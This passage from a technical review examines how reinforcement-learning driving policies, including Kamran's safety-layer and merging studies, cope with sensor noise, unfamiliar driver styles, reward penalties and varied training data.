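It is unclear from Kamran's description whether the layer caps an assumed speed that is already above the limit. Either way, the emergency leave is available only without noise. With noise, the ego vehicle may advance only while it can still stop.

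The guarantee also depends on whether the layer is given the true noise level during a test, which neither publication states. Both use the same symbols for the noise and the margins, which suggests that the margins grew with the noise. If the margins instead stayed at their training values while σd rose to 5 m, about 27% of distance readings would place a car more than 3 m farther away than it was, and the layer could approve an unsafe action. On a real road, someone would have to estimate the maximum error, and too low an estimate would have the same effect.

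### Average returns and an adjustable attitude to risk

The reward differs from the one in the merging study. The policy gets +1 for reaching the far side, −1 if the safety layer rejects an action, and 0 otherwise. During training, a rejected action also ends the episode. There is no penalty for time, so the only reason to hurry is that discounting makes a later reward worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, reaching the goal 10 seconds later is worth 0.72 instead of 1. Going at once is then better than waiting only if the chance of rejection is below 14%.

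Besides the DQN and the hand-written rule-based driver, Kamran tested an implicit quantile network (IQN), a form of distributional reinforcement learning. An IQN learns the whole distribution of returns for each action rather than just the average that a DQN learns.

Knowing the spread allows an engineer to adjust how cautious the IQN policy is. It ranks actions by their conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

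$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[Z\mid Z\le F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the return and $F_Z^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the value below which a fraction α of returns fall. Suppose that accelerating returns 0.9 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, while waiting always returns 0.6. Accelerating returns 0.71 on average, so a policy that maximises the average accelerates. At α = 0.2, only the worst fifth of outcomes counts. Half of those are rejections, which return −1, so the average for accelerating falls to −0.05 and the policy waits. It would switch to accelerating once α rose above about 0.63. Kamran drew α at random for each training episode, so one network learned to drive at every setting and the engineer can choose the setting after training.

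### Crossing times and interventions

The next table gives the average crossing time and the interference score in three test environments. Because the score uses squared jerk, one emergency command at the full 5 m/s³ adds 25 to a run's total. Kamran reported IQN twice, once with the α that gave the fastest crossing and once with the α that gave the least interference.

| Policy | No noise, 30% cooperative | σd = 2 m, 30% cooperative | σd = 2 m, 70% cooperative |
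|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, fastest α | 9.8 s; 25.0 | 8.8 s; 43.1 | 9.9 s; 33.3 |
| IQN, most comfortable α | 11.7 s; 10.0 | 11.1 s; 25.5 | 12.2 s; 18.8 |
| DQN | 20.0 s; 10.8 | 21.4 s; 14.2 | 21.3 s; 20.1 |
| Rule-based | 7.7 s; 83.6 | 7.8 s; 92.3 | 7.7 s; 103.1 |

The rule-based driver needed the equivalent of three or four full-strength emergency commands per crossing. DQN needed less than one but was much slower. IQN came much closer than DQN to the rule-based driver's speed, with far less emergency intervention than the rule-based driver needed. Without noise, IQN's comfortable setting was faster than DQN and needed less intervention.

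The comparison somewhat favours IQN because Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of α and reported the best result for each measure, while each of the other methods had only one attempt. A car would need its α set before it reached a junction, and Kamran and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work.

The ability to adjust risk can't fully explain why DQN was slower than IQN. Kamran objects that ordinary reinforcement learning ignores risk, and so chooses a risky action whenever its average return is higher. This should make DQN drive boldly, but it was slower than IQN at every risk setting he plotted, including the cautious ones. Part of the difference may come from chance differences in how the two networks trained, and the published times and scores don't include the spread across repeated training runs.

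With 30% of drivers cooperative, raising the sensor noise σd from 0 to 2 m increased the interference score by 10% for the rule-based driver and 31% for DQN. IQN's score rose by 72% at the fastest setting and by about 150% at the comfortable one. IQN was therefore the most sensitive to noise in relative terms, but its score stayed well below the rule-based driver's.

These increases don't measure poor generalisation alone, because noise makes the junction harder for any policy, including one trained specifically for σd = 2 m. Kamran trained no such policy, so the results don't show how much of the increase better training could have avoided. If the safety margins grew with the noise, the layer would also have rejected actions that it approved at lower noise, even if the policy had driven identically.

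The rule-based driver's results are weak evidence about those margins. It always takes the fastest approved action, so wider margins should make it wait longer. Its average time rose by only 0.06 s when σd went from 0 to 2 m, although the full margins would have grown from zero to 6 m and 12 m/s. The layer may not have widened its margins, or the imaginary hidden cars, which don't depend on noise, may usually have made the driver wait.

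The last two columns differ only in how many drivers yield. A policy that recognised yielding and used it should cross sooner when 70% of drivers are cooperative than when 30% are. DQN was only 0.15 s faster, and both IQN settings were about a second slower. Kamran shows a pair of scenes in which IQN assigns a higher value to accelerating after the other driver slows, so the network reacts to yielding at least sometimes. The layer may be part of the reason the policies did not cross much sooner, because it assumes a car that has stopped to yield could accelerate at any moment.

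### Noise beyond the training level

In the wider test, with σd from 0 to 5 m, IQN's interference rose with the noise, and lowering α reduced that interference. The rule-based driver's interference was high at every noise level, while DQN's stayed low, so counting only interventions would make DQN look robust.

The crossing times suggest that the safety layer seldom intervened because DQN drove so slowly. DQN was a milder version of the policy that always stops at the end of the slip road. Kamran notes that DQN looks comfortable in this test but is the slowest of the three. He gives no crossing times above σd = 2 m, however, so it isn't clear how much extra waiting came with IQN's lower interference at small α.

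According to the dissertation's abstract, history-based policies do not generalise to slightly different noise. DQN and IQN are both history-based, yet at twice the training noise both still crossed without collisions, with more interference and little change in time. Kamran and colleagues describe this driving as reliable. With the safety layer in place, the study therefore shows a gradual loss of comfort, a much milder effect than the abstract suggests. Kamran and colleagues didn't run the trained DQN and IQN policies without the layer, so the study can't show how many crashes the layer prevented.

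### Noise tests on a motorway and in a real car

In two other tests from the same period, researchers also reported that policies tolerated noise. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to drive on a two-lane motorway. One network chose between staying in lane and changing lanes, and other networks handled the steering and acceleration. During training, each reading had a random error, with every value up to a fixed maximum equally likely. For readings of other cars, the maximum was 1 m in distance and 1 km/h in speed. They then multiplied all the errors by the same factor and measured the average reward of ten trained policies. They judged the effect to be small up to a factor of seven.

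The sevenfold increase started from a low noise level. A uniform error of up to 7 km/h has a standard deviation of 1.1 m/s, about half that of the speed noise Kamran used in training. The distance error was larger by comparison, with a standard deviation of 4.0 m. The policy also acted 40 times a second and could change its acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s² each time. If each reading had a fresh error, as the description implies, one bad reading would barely have affected the car's motion before the next one arrived.

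Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Decision and Control*, tested a learned policy in a real car at a real intersection. A traffic simulator supplied the other vehicles and the traffic lights because the law did not allow the test in real traffic. The car made one left turn at each of seven noise levels. At the highest level, the noise for other vehicles had a standard deviation of 0.30 m in position, 0.30 m/s in speed and 8.4° in heading.

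The heading error was probably the hardest for the policy to handle. The policy had learned from predictions 2.5 seconds ahead. Over that time, an 8.4° heading error moves the predicted position of a car travelling at 8 m/s by 2.9 m, while a speed error of 0.30 m/s moves it by only 0.75 m. Guan and colleagues found that steering, acceleration, sideways speed and rate of turn hardly changed over the first four noise levels. These measurements varied more at the higher levels but stayed within a range the researchers considered reasonable.

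| Study | Training noise (standard deviation) | Test noise (standard deviation) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran | 1 m; 2 m/s | up to 5 m; 10 m/s | emergency interference |
| Duan and colleagues | 0.6 m; 0.2 m/s | 4.0 m; 1.1 m/s at seven times training | average reward |
| Guan and colleagues | none described | up to 0.30 m; 0.30 m/s | steadiness of the car |

The word "robust" therefore refers to three different results. A car can turn smoothly and still choose the wrong gap, and one successful turn per noise level is very little evidence about rare crashes. Guan and colleagues also used a safety check that could override the policy, so their result, like Kamran's, reflects both the policy and the check. None of the three experiments compared training at one noise level with training at several. A fair comparison would test both kinds of policy at a noise level neither had trained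 at, alongside a policy trained specifically at that level to show what was achievable.

### Biased, delayed and missing detections

These experiments add random errors centred on zero, which largely cancel over several readings. Real perception systems also make errors that persist across readings. Tracking software smooths successive measurements, so an error in one reading tends to carry over into the next. It may also wait for several scans before it reports a new car, lose track of a car, or mistake a radar reflection for one.

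A drifting sensor error can be mistaken for a driver's intention. Suppose the speed error for another car falls steadily from +1 to −1 m/s over five readings, or 1.2 seconds. A car at constant speed then seems to brake at 1.7 m/s², which is harder than the 1.0 m/s² setting of Kamran's early brakers. A policy trained only with independent errors would rarely have encountered such a steady fall caused by sensor error, and might accelerate in front of a driver who had no plan to yield. A constant bias cancels out of the estimated deceleration, but it makes the car seem likely to arrive earlier or later than it will.

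Delay can make the safety layer fail even when random noise is low. A car travelling at 12 m/s covers 6 m in half a second, twice the 3 m distance margin at the training noise level. An engineer who knew the longest possible delay could add enough margin to allow for it, but could not work out how much to add from an estimate of random noise alone. Adversarial experiments are a harsher test still, because they search for errors that mislead a particular policy.

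A missed car is worse, because there is no measurement to put a margin around. Kamran's layer allows for hidden cars only in areas it has identified as blocked from view. If the sensors fail to detect a car in plain sight, the layer treats that stretch of road as empty and may approve an action that leads to a crash. A phantom car makes the ego vehicle brake or wait unnecessarily, which would lengthen the crossing times.

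## Experiments that change how other drivers behave

The noise experiments made the measurements worse without changing how other drivers behaved. Kamran's merging study instead gives the policy exact positions and speeds and varies how the cooperative drivers yield from one environment to the next. It is the dissertation's only simulated test of new driving styles, so it is the obvious place to check the abstract's claim about generalists.

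### Three merging environments

Kamran started from an open-source simulator that contains only non-cooperative drivers. He modified randomly chosen drivers to yield, and built three environments that differ in when these cooperative drivers brake. In the early-brake environment, they all brake early (comfortable deceleration 1.0 m/s²). In the late-brake environment, they all hold their speed until just before the conflict zone and brake late (5.0 m/s²). In the mixed environment, each cooperative driver is randomly assigned one of these two braking styles.

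Kamran trained history-based specialists in the early-brake and late-brake environments, and a generalist in all the environments at once. He then tested the policies in each environment for ten rounds of 100 episodes. Another policy took its intentions from a separate estimator that kept learning during the test, which gave it an advantage over the others.

By the reasoning in the worked example with Bayes' rule, an early-brake specialist moved among late brakers should wait for drivers who would have let it in, which is slow but safe. A late-brake specialist moved among early brakers could crash more often if it had learned to gamble that drivers who hold their speed will yield, since among early brakers those drivers almost never do. It probably wouldn't have learned this, though, because the gamble in the example was worthwhile only if the chance of cooperation exceeded 90%, and the chance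 is well below that for a driver who may or may not yield.

Non-cooperative drivers behave the same way in all three environments, so the experiment doesn't test the most dangerous kind of new style, in which drivers who won't yield start to look like drivers who will.

### What the specialists and the generalist did

The late-brake specialist earned a higher average return than the early-brake specialist in all three environments. The generalist beat the late-brake specialist among early brakers and roughly matched it in the other two environments.

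Kamran attributes the difference between the specialists to the gaps they trained on. Late brakers leave little room, so a policy trained among them has to learn to merge into tight gaps and can then handle large ones too. A policy trained among early brakers learns to use only large gaps and lets most other drivers go first.

This tested the specialists on behaviour they had not seen in training. The late-brake specialist had never met an early braker, yet it did better among early brakers than the policy trained with them. Kamran writes elsewhere in the dissertation that a specialist cannot be transferred to environments with new cooperative manoeuvres, and he expects a generalist to need complex networks and huge amounts of data. In his own experiment, however, the late-brake specialist transferred well, and the generalist at least roughly matched both specialists everywhere.

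It is odd, though, that the early-brake specialist did worse than the other specialist in its own training environment. Both received the same kind of input, so if the early-brake specialist had learned the best policy for that environment, the other could have beaten it there only by chance. It had evidently learned a worse policy, perhaps because large gaps were common enough that it seldom had to try a small one. The comparison therefore mixes how well each policy copes with new drivers with how well it learned to merge in the first place.

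The generalist's result provides even less evidence about new styles, because the generalist trained in every environment in which Kamran tested it. Testing the abstract's claim would require leaving a style out of training, but with only two styles, that would turn the generalist into a specialist. Kamran illustrates a cooperative driver who changes lanes instead of braking, which could have been a third style, but the simulated drivers only ever brake. The generalist matched or beat the specialists, which is compatible with the abstract's claim but does not directly support it.

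### Policies that know the true intentions

A policy can do badly with an unfamiliar driver either because it misjudges the driver's intention or because it judges the intention correctly but responds badly. Kamran's data can partly separate these causes, because he also trained two specialist policies that received every driver's true intention from the simulator. That information covered which drivers would yield, but not how they would yield. If these policies do worse with a new driving style, the cause must be how they respond.

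| Test environment | Measure | Trained among early brakers | Trained among late brakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-brake | average return | 0.933 ± 0.003 | 0.942 ± 0.003 |
| | collisions | 1% | 2% |
| | episode length | 52.5 ± 1.2 s | 48.2 ± 0.4 s |
| Late-brake | average return | 0.93 ± 0.003 | 0.94 ± 0.004 |
| | collisions | 2% | 2% |
| | episode length | 53.3 ± 1.2 s | 48.4 ± 0.6 s |
| Mixed | average return | 0.93 ± 0.006 | 0.94 ± 0.003 |
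| | collisions | 2% | 2% |
| | episode length | 53.5 ± 0.4 s | 49.3 ± 1.0 s |

Changing the other drivers' braking style made almost no difference. The policy trained among early brakers scored 0.933 with them and 0.93 among late brakers, while the policy trained among late brakers scored 0.94 with them and 0.942 among early brakers. Both differences are within the stated spread. A policy given the drivers' intentions therefore performs about equally well with either of these two styles.

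A difference in skill could explain the whole ranking of the history-based specialists without any misreading. Neither policy in the table could misread an intention, yet the one trained among late brakers again did better everywhere, including in the other policy's training environment. It was 4.3 seconds faster among early brakers and 4.9 seconds faster among late brakers. This advantage hardly depends on which drivers the policy met, which fits Kamran's account of practice with tight gaps.

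The training results are better evidence that hidden intentions matter. In the late-brake environment, the history-based policies took longer to learn than the policy with true intentions and never reached its best reward, although longer histories helped somewhat. Having to infer intentions is therefore a disadvantage even among familiar drivers. It is still unknown how much this disadvantage grows among unfamiliar drivers, which could be measured by comparing both kinds of policy in the same new environment.

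Knowing the intentions did not prevent crashes either. The policy trained among late brakers crashed in 2% of merges even when tested among late brakers. Under Kamran's reward, a crash scores 1.25 less than a success, so a 2% crash risk lowers the expected reward by 0.025, about as much as eight ordinary time steps do. A policy that accepts that risk to save nine steps per merge therefore earns a higher expected reward. The difference between collision rates of 1% and 2% is too small to interpret, since it could be due to chance even with 1,000 episodes per entry.

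The published figures are also hard to reconcile. With 2% collisions, the average return cannot exceed 0.975. A return of 0.94 then allows only about 12 ordinary time steps, or one decision every four seconds in a 48-second episode. That is implausibly slow for a policy that controls acceleration, so the printed reward or the unit of episode length may be wrong. The comparison between the columns should still hold despite such an error, but it would be unwise to use these returns to separate the effect of crashes from that of delay.

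### Collision penalties tuned to one kind of traffic

The reward can cause trouble in new traffic even when the policy reads every driver correctly. Suppose that success earns 1, a crash earns −λ, and waiting for a safer gap lowers the return by $c$. Going now with crash probability $p$ returns $1-p(1+\lambda)$, and waiting returns $1-c$, so going is better as long as

$$p<\frac{c}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty λ sets how much risk the policy should accept to save a given amount of time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* analyzes published reward functions in a similar way.

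 For one of them, that 2021 analysis put the point of indifference at 0.11 km of driving per collision.

Kamran's merging reward looks similarly lenient when the alternative is never to merge. Ignoring the time penalties, a policy that crashed in 80% of its attempts would score zero, the same as a car that stayed parked at the end of the slip road. A sensible training run would not produce such a policy, because the car can nearly always wait for a better gap. Still, the 80% figure implies that most of the incentive to avoid crashes comes from losing the reward for reaching the goal, rather than from the crash penalty itself.

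Engineers usually set the collision penalty by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a sweep that varied this penalty from 1 to 5 and the penalty for each action from 0 to 0.05, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The settings produced different compromises between safety and speed. If the penalty for waiting is 0.05, the acceptable crash risk falls from 2.5% at a collision penalty of 1 to about 0.8% at a collision penalty of 5.

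Kamran himself tested a much narrower range of penalties, training policies at simulated intersections with values of 0.10, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20. He used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Policies trained with higher penalties drove more safely but more slowly, so he concluded that the final behaviour is sensitive to the reward parameters.

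According to the formula, doubling the penalty from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the acceptable crash risk by only about 8%, for example from 4.5% to 4.2% when waiting lowers the reward by 0.05. The large change in behaviour therefore probably came partly from the training process as well as from the incentives. Kamran notes that some of the policies had not fully converged within the fixed training time. If training did contribute, engineers would face a different problem, because small changes in the reward could have effects that nobody can calculate in advance.

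He also argues that this sensitivity can stop a policy from transferring to denser traffic, less cooperative drivers or noisier sensors. The sweep did not test this, but an invented example shows how it could happen. A policy can either go at the first opportunity or wait for an empty stretch of road. Going causes a crash with one in ten non-cooperative drivers and no cooperative ones. Waiting is safe but carries a penalty of 0.05, and the penalty for a collision is 0.25.

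| | 80% of drivers cooperative | 20% of drivers cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate if the policy goes | 2% | 8% |
| Return if it goes | 0.975 | 0.90 |
| Return if it waits | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Better choice under this reward | go | wait |

A policy trained in the friendly traffic keeps merging when moved to the hostile traffic, and crashes in 8% of merges. A policy trained in the hostile traffic and moved to the friendly traffic keeps waiting when merging would have earned a higher reward.

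Retraining in the new traffic may not solve the problem. Suppose the engineer wants a crash rate of at most 1%. In the hostile traffic, a penalty of 0.25 seems sufficient, because the policy waits and never crashes. But when the policy is retrained with the same penalty among friendly drivers, it goes and crashes in 2% of merges. The engineer would have to raise the penalty above 1.5 to make it wait there.

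### Limits on risk instead of penalties

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the engineer specify the limit and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty. The policy maximises its expected return while keeping its expected cost below a threshold $C$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le C$$

If the cost $c_t$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, $C$ is roughly the permitted crash rate. A common method multiplies the cost by a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. In the example's friendly traffic, with a limit of 1%, the multiplier would settle at 1.5. At that value, going and waiting score the same, and the best permitted policy goes half the time. In the hostile traffic, waiting is better even without a penalty, so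 the multiplier would fall to zero.

Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to merging in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*. They varied both the chance of meeting cooperative drivers and how those drivers cooperated. They report that a reward engineered for safety and utility in one environment may not give the best behaviour once the traffic dynamics change, and that constrained algorithms stayed safe and efficient without any tuning of reward parameters.

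This removes some of the engineer's work, but a limit on expected cost applies only to the traffic the policy trained in. In the example, the policy that goes half the time among friendly drivers meets its 1% limit exactly. If it moves to the hostile traffic without further training, it will crash in 4% of merges. The multiplier can't correct this, because it changes only during training.

A constraint may not keep the crash rate steady, even in the traffic where a policy trains. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods at two traffic densities, with a 0.5 or 0.8 probability of a new vehicle appearing each second. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm for continuous controls such as acceleration, and SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to it. The paper's own method constrains a predicted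 risk score. The table gives average collision rates over policies trained with five random seeds.

| Method | Left turn without signals, lighter traffic | Same, denser traffic | Two signalled junctions, lighter traffic | Same, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
| SAC-Lag | 1% | 5% | 18% | 23% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 2% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The multiplier reduced the extra crashes in dense traffic but didn't eliminate them. The benefit is uncertain because the difference between SAC and SAC-Lag in dense traffic is smaller than the reported standard deviations, which are between 6 and 12 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' method did better, but its limit is harder to interpret than a crash rate. The limit is a threshold of 0.5 on a risk score that gives predicted cost a weight of 0.9 and the model's uncertainty a weight of 0.1, and someone still has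 to choose those numbers.

### Varied traffic and unfamiliar drivers

Traffic density is also different from driving style. When more cars arrive per second, gaps become rarer and shorter, but a driver who slows down may still intend the same thing. A policy could handle the change in density well and still misjudge a driver who brakes late.

Hu and colleagues included more varied behaviour in a second simulator, CARLA. The policies drove on a motorway with 15 to 25 other vehicles, each with a target speed between 40 and 70 km/h. In every episode, either the car in front suddenly stopped or a car in the next lane cut in, although these events are rare on real roads. The policies had also trained in this scenario, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds of emergency.

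The method might help with unfamiliar drivers because it estimates uncertainty. It trains several models to predict what the surrounding cars will do and treats disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty. When uncertainty is high, it raises its estimate of the risk and plans over a shorter period. Like other detectors of unfamiliar inputs, it is more likely to detect a cooperative driver who changes lanes than one who slows in a familiar way for an unfamiliar reason.

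*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right kind of variation. It tests the policy with different driving styles among the surrounding vehicles, as well as different traffic densities and adversarial events. As in Kamran's merging study, the policy receives exact vehicle states from the simulator, so sensor error cannot explain a misread driver. The test measures generalisation to unseen driving styles only if those styles were absent from training.

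Their design makes the policy less dependent on reading drivers correctly. Up to 11 deep Q-networks share the driving, and a rule based on safe distance decides which of them are active. The safe distance is the gap at which a following car can still avoid a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. In the simplest case, where the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped, it is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\,\delta t+\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_l^2}{2a_l}$$

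where $v$ and $a$ are the speed and maximum braking of the following car, $v_l$ and $a_l$ are those of the car in front, and $\delta t$ is the follower's reaction time. For a car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 8 m/s² for both and a reaction time of one second, the distance is 39 m. It makes no difference whether the driver in front usually brakes early or late.

When the ego vehicle merges, the safe following distance depends on the driving style of the person behind it, because the calculation has to assume how quickly that driver will react. If the driver takes two seconds to react instead of one, the safe distance grows from 39 m to 64 m. A rule that assumes one second would approve a merge in front of a distracted driver who cannot stop in time.

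Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos combined a learned policy with safety rules in an earlier motorway study.

Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), describes tests in randomly generated traffic that was new to the policy, with and without driver imperfections and measurement errors. Some of the human-driven cars had a higher desired speed than the ego vehicle, and some had a lower one. All of them followed the Krauss model, another car-following formula, in the SUMO traffic simulator.

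This test uses unseen situations, but its drivers are less novel than they may sound. A driver with a different desired speed still follows the same formula, and SUMO's imperfection setting disturbs a driver's behaviour rather than creating a lasting style such as late braking.

The safety rules draw on responsibility-sensitive safety, a formal model of how a car must behave to avoid being at fault in an accident. Makantasis and colleagues added them because, in their view, learning alone cannot guarantee collision-free driving when accidents are so rare. The rules are meant to ensure that the automated car is never responsible for a crash, but an inattentive driver could still hit it from behind.

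As in Kamran's intersection study, it is hard to judge a policy by its collision record when safety rules restrict its actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, a driver that picked at random from the actions its safety check allowed had no collisions in any of three scenarios, and neither did a policy trained under the same restriction. The random driver was slower, taking 77, 76 and 87 steps in the three scenarios, compared with 17, 22 and 28 for the trained policy.

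In a test with unfamiliar drivers, delay shows how well a policy generalises only if the new traffic is no harder than the old. A driving rule that was never trained can serve as a control for difficulty. Hu and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model to control the ego vehicle. It completed 93% of runs at the two signalled junctions in dense traffic, but only 46% on a longer route with roundabouts and a motorway. Its parameters had not been fitted to either road by reinforcement learning, so the drop reflects how difficult the route was for that rule, not overly narrow training. If a learned policy's completion rate fell by as much, a similar comparison would be needed before attributing the drop to poor generalisation.

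## Experiments that widen the training set

Kamran's generalist policy was trained and tested on the same two braking styles. If two styles are too few, the natural remedy is to add more. Several research groups have tried widening the training set, one with more than a billion kilometres of simulated driving. This usually improved performance in situations absent from training. How far that applies to new driving styles depends on what the researchers varied, because adding many new roads may not add any new kinds of driver.

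### More roads and denser traffic

The PGDrive simulator builds roads by joining blocks of seven types, including curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, and removes any block that overlaps the existing road. Li, Peng and colleagues used it in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020) to measure how performance on new roads changes with the number of training roads. They trained policies on seven sets of between 1 and 1,000 scenes and tested them all on the same held-out scenes.

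Policies trained on one scene drove well in that scene but badly in others. As the training sets grew, the policies reached their destination more often on the test scenes and crashed or left the road less often. With the larger sets, test performance caught up with training performance, partly because performance on the training scenes fell as the sets became more varied.

Safety followed the same pattern in a second experiment, which put obstacles on the road and let the car drive on after each crash. Policies trained on few scenes crashed rarely in those scenes but often in new ones, even when a Lagrange multiplier pushed the average during training towards a limit of three crashes per episode. The multiplier did roughly halve the number of crashes on test scenes compared with a fixed penalty. A limit on risk that holds in training can evidently fail on a new road as well as in new traffic.

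PGDrive varies its drivers much less than its roads. The simulator samples a target speed for each car and makes the car aggressive or conservative, but every car follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a rule for changing lanes. The simulator generates drivers for the test scenes in the same way. Training on 1,000 scenes therefore exposes a policy to more drivers than training on ten, but the test doesn't include any new type of driver.

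One experiment tested a traffic condition outside the training range. Li, Peng and colleagues trained one policy with one car per 100 m of lane, and another with densities from zero to one car per 25 m. They tested both policies at one car per 20 m and one per 17 m, both denser than either policy's training traffic. The policy trained on the range of densities did better, so varied training can help somewhat outside the range it covers, though denser traffic is not a new driving style.

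Another comparison supports the earlier warning about new combinations of familiar features. One policy trained on 300 one-block roads and another on 100 three-block roads, for a total of 300 blocks each. The second policy did better on new three-block roads, so learning to handle each block separately was not enough.

### Drivers with randomised rewards

To widen the range of drivers, an engineer can give each one something different to want and let it learn how to get it. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, did this at a T-junction without traffic lights, where the ego vehicle has to turn left into a stream of cars. Each of those cars has the reward

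$$R^i=r^i+\beta^i r^0$$

where $r^i$ is the car's own reward for driving fast and reaching its goal without a crash, and $r^0$ is the ego vehicle's reward. The preference $\beta^i$ sets how much the driver cares about the ego vehicle. If it is positive, the driver gains by letting the ego vehicle in, and if it is negative, the driver gains by keeping it out.

These preferences can be extreme. When the two cars collide, both receive the same failure penalty, so the other driver's total is $(1+\beta)$ times that penalty. At β = 3, the driver receives four times the ordinary penalty. At β = −1, the two terms cancel and the driver receives no penalty for the crash, and below −1 the driver is rewarded for it.

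Training one network on the full range of preferences failed at first because the drivers meant to be aggressive didn't drive aggressively. Lee and colleagues therefore trained five guide policies, for β = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They then trained a single network, which takes β as an input, on values drawn from the whole range between −1 and 3. When a value was within 0.1 of a guide's, which happened 20% of the time, an extra term in the training objective pulled the network's choices towards that guide's.

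Finally, they trained the ego vehicle's policy among these drivers and IDM drivers, chosen with equal probability. The policy receives only positions and speeds, so it has to infer other drivers' preferences from their movement, using a separately trained network that summarises each car's recent history. They then changed the other drivers in two ways to test the policy.

| Test drivers | Range of β | What is new to the ego policy |
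|---|---|---|
| Guided network | −1 to 3 | nothing |
| Separate policies trained with another algorithm | −1 to 3 | how drivers act on a given preference |
| Guided network | −3 to 3 | preferences below −1 |
| Separate policies trained with another algorithm | −3 to 3 | both |

In the second row, almost only the driving style changes. The drivers have the same preferences as in training but learned a different way to satisfy them. The third row tests coverage, since a third of the sampled preferences are more hostile than any in training.

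A policy from earlier work, trained only with IDM drivers, did well among IDM drivers but crashed often among the learned drivers. The policy trained with guided drivers did better than the comparison policies in the held-out tests. In one of the hardest tests, the IDM-trained policy pushed into a narrow gap and crashed, while the policy trained with guided drivers waited for the aggressive cars to pass and turned in front of two conservative ones.

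A wide range of driver parameters is only useful if it produces a wide range of behaviour. The most informative comparison is with a third policy, which trained among IDM drivers and learned drivers whose network had no guides. It did well with those drivers and poorly with the held-out ones. Both ego policies had trained among learned drivers with preferences from −1 to 3, but the unguided drivers didn't drive aggressively even at the aggressive end of that range, so the third policy learned little about aggressive driving.

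This is direct evidence that training with varied drivers can help a policy handle unfamiliar ones, but the setting is narrow. Cars at a single junction choose among target speeds of 0, 0.5 and 3 m/s, so the fastest travel at about 11 km/h. The most hostile test drivers are poor models of people, since few people would want to crash. Varied training clearly helped, but the policy used for comparison crashes often, so doing better than it is a modest standard.

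### Conflicting tasks in one network

A generalist can perform poorly even on tasks inside its training range because one set of network weights has to serve every task, and an update that improves one task can make another worse. This is usually called interference. The falling training performance in PGDrive may be an example. The first attempt by Lee and colleagues is a clearer one, because a single network failed to learn aggressive driving that specialised guides could learn. The same network learned it once it had guides to imitate, so it was able to represent the behaviour but hadn't learned it from ordinary training on the mixture.

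The trade-off is easier to measure in drone racing, where lap times show how much speed a generalist policy gives up. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on many racetracks in parallel and replaced each track once the policy stopped improving on it. The policy completed 69.8% of unseen tracks, compared with 2.4% for an earlier generalist and none for specialists trained on a single track. The researchers conclude that strong generalisation is possible "without a fundamental performance trade-off."

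Specialists were still faster on their own tracks, however.

| Track | Generalist, simulated lap | Specialist, simulated lap | Extra time for the generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 s | 2.55 s | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 s | 4.10 s | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 s | 2.34 s | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 s | 4.70 s | 9% |

Green and colleagues describe their generalist as only 14.5% slower, a figure that matches the average time difference divided by the generalist's own lap time. The generalist took 18% longer than the specialists on average. The trade-off was much smaller than in earlier work, but it did not disappear. A larger network or longer training might reduce it further, so it may not be fundamental.

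The kind of variety mattered here as well. Placing gates at random, instead of along smooth curves that a drone could fly, halved the combined score for success and speed. Many random tracks were impossible or taught the policy little. Drawing IDM parameters at random has a similar drawback.

Drone racing is only a partial guide to driving among people, because the drone observes its next two gates and nobody on the track has a hidden intention. Adding memory to the drone's policy lowered its score by 13%, whereas Kamran's merging policies learned somewhat better with longer histories. The lap times measure how much speed a policy loses by learning many tasks at once, but don't show the effect of misreading another driver.

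### Caution as a compromise

A policy can also handle every driver in its training set by treating them all as dangerous. Suppose that going at once works with drivers who yield but causes a crash with those who don't, and that the policy can't tell them apart in time. With the rewards from the theory section's worked example, waiting always returns 0.875. If 8% of training drivers refuse to yield, going returns 0.90 on average, so the policy goes. If the engineer adds aggressive drivers until 12% refuse, going returns 0.85 on average and the policy waits for everyone, including the 88% who would have yielded.

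Waiting is the correct action in that traffic, but the policy would also wait in friendlier traffic, where it doesn't need to. More training examples wouldn't change this, because the policy would need some way to detect which kind of traffic it was in.

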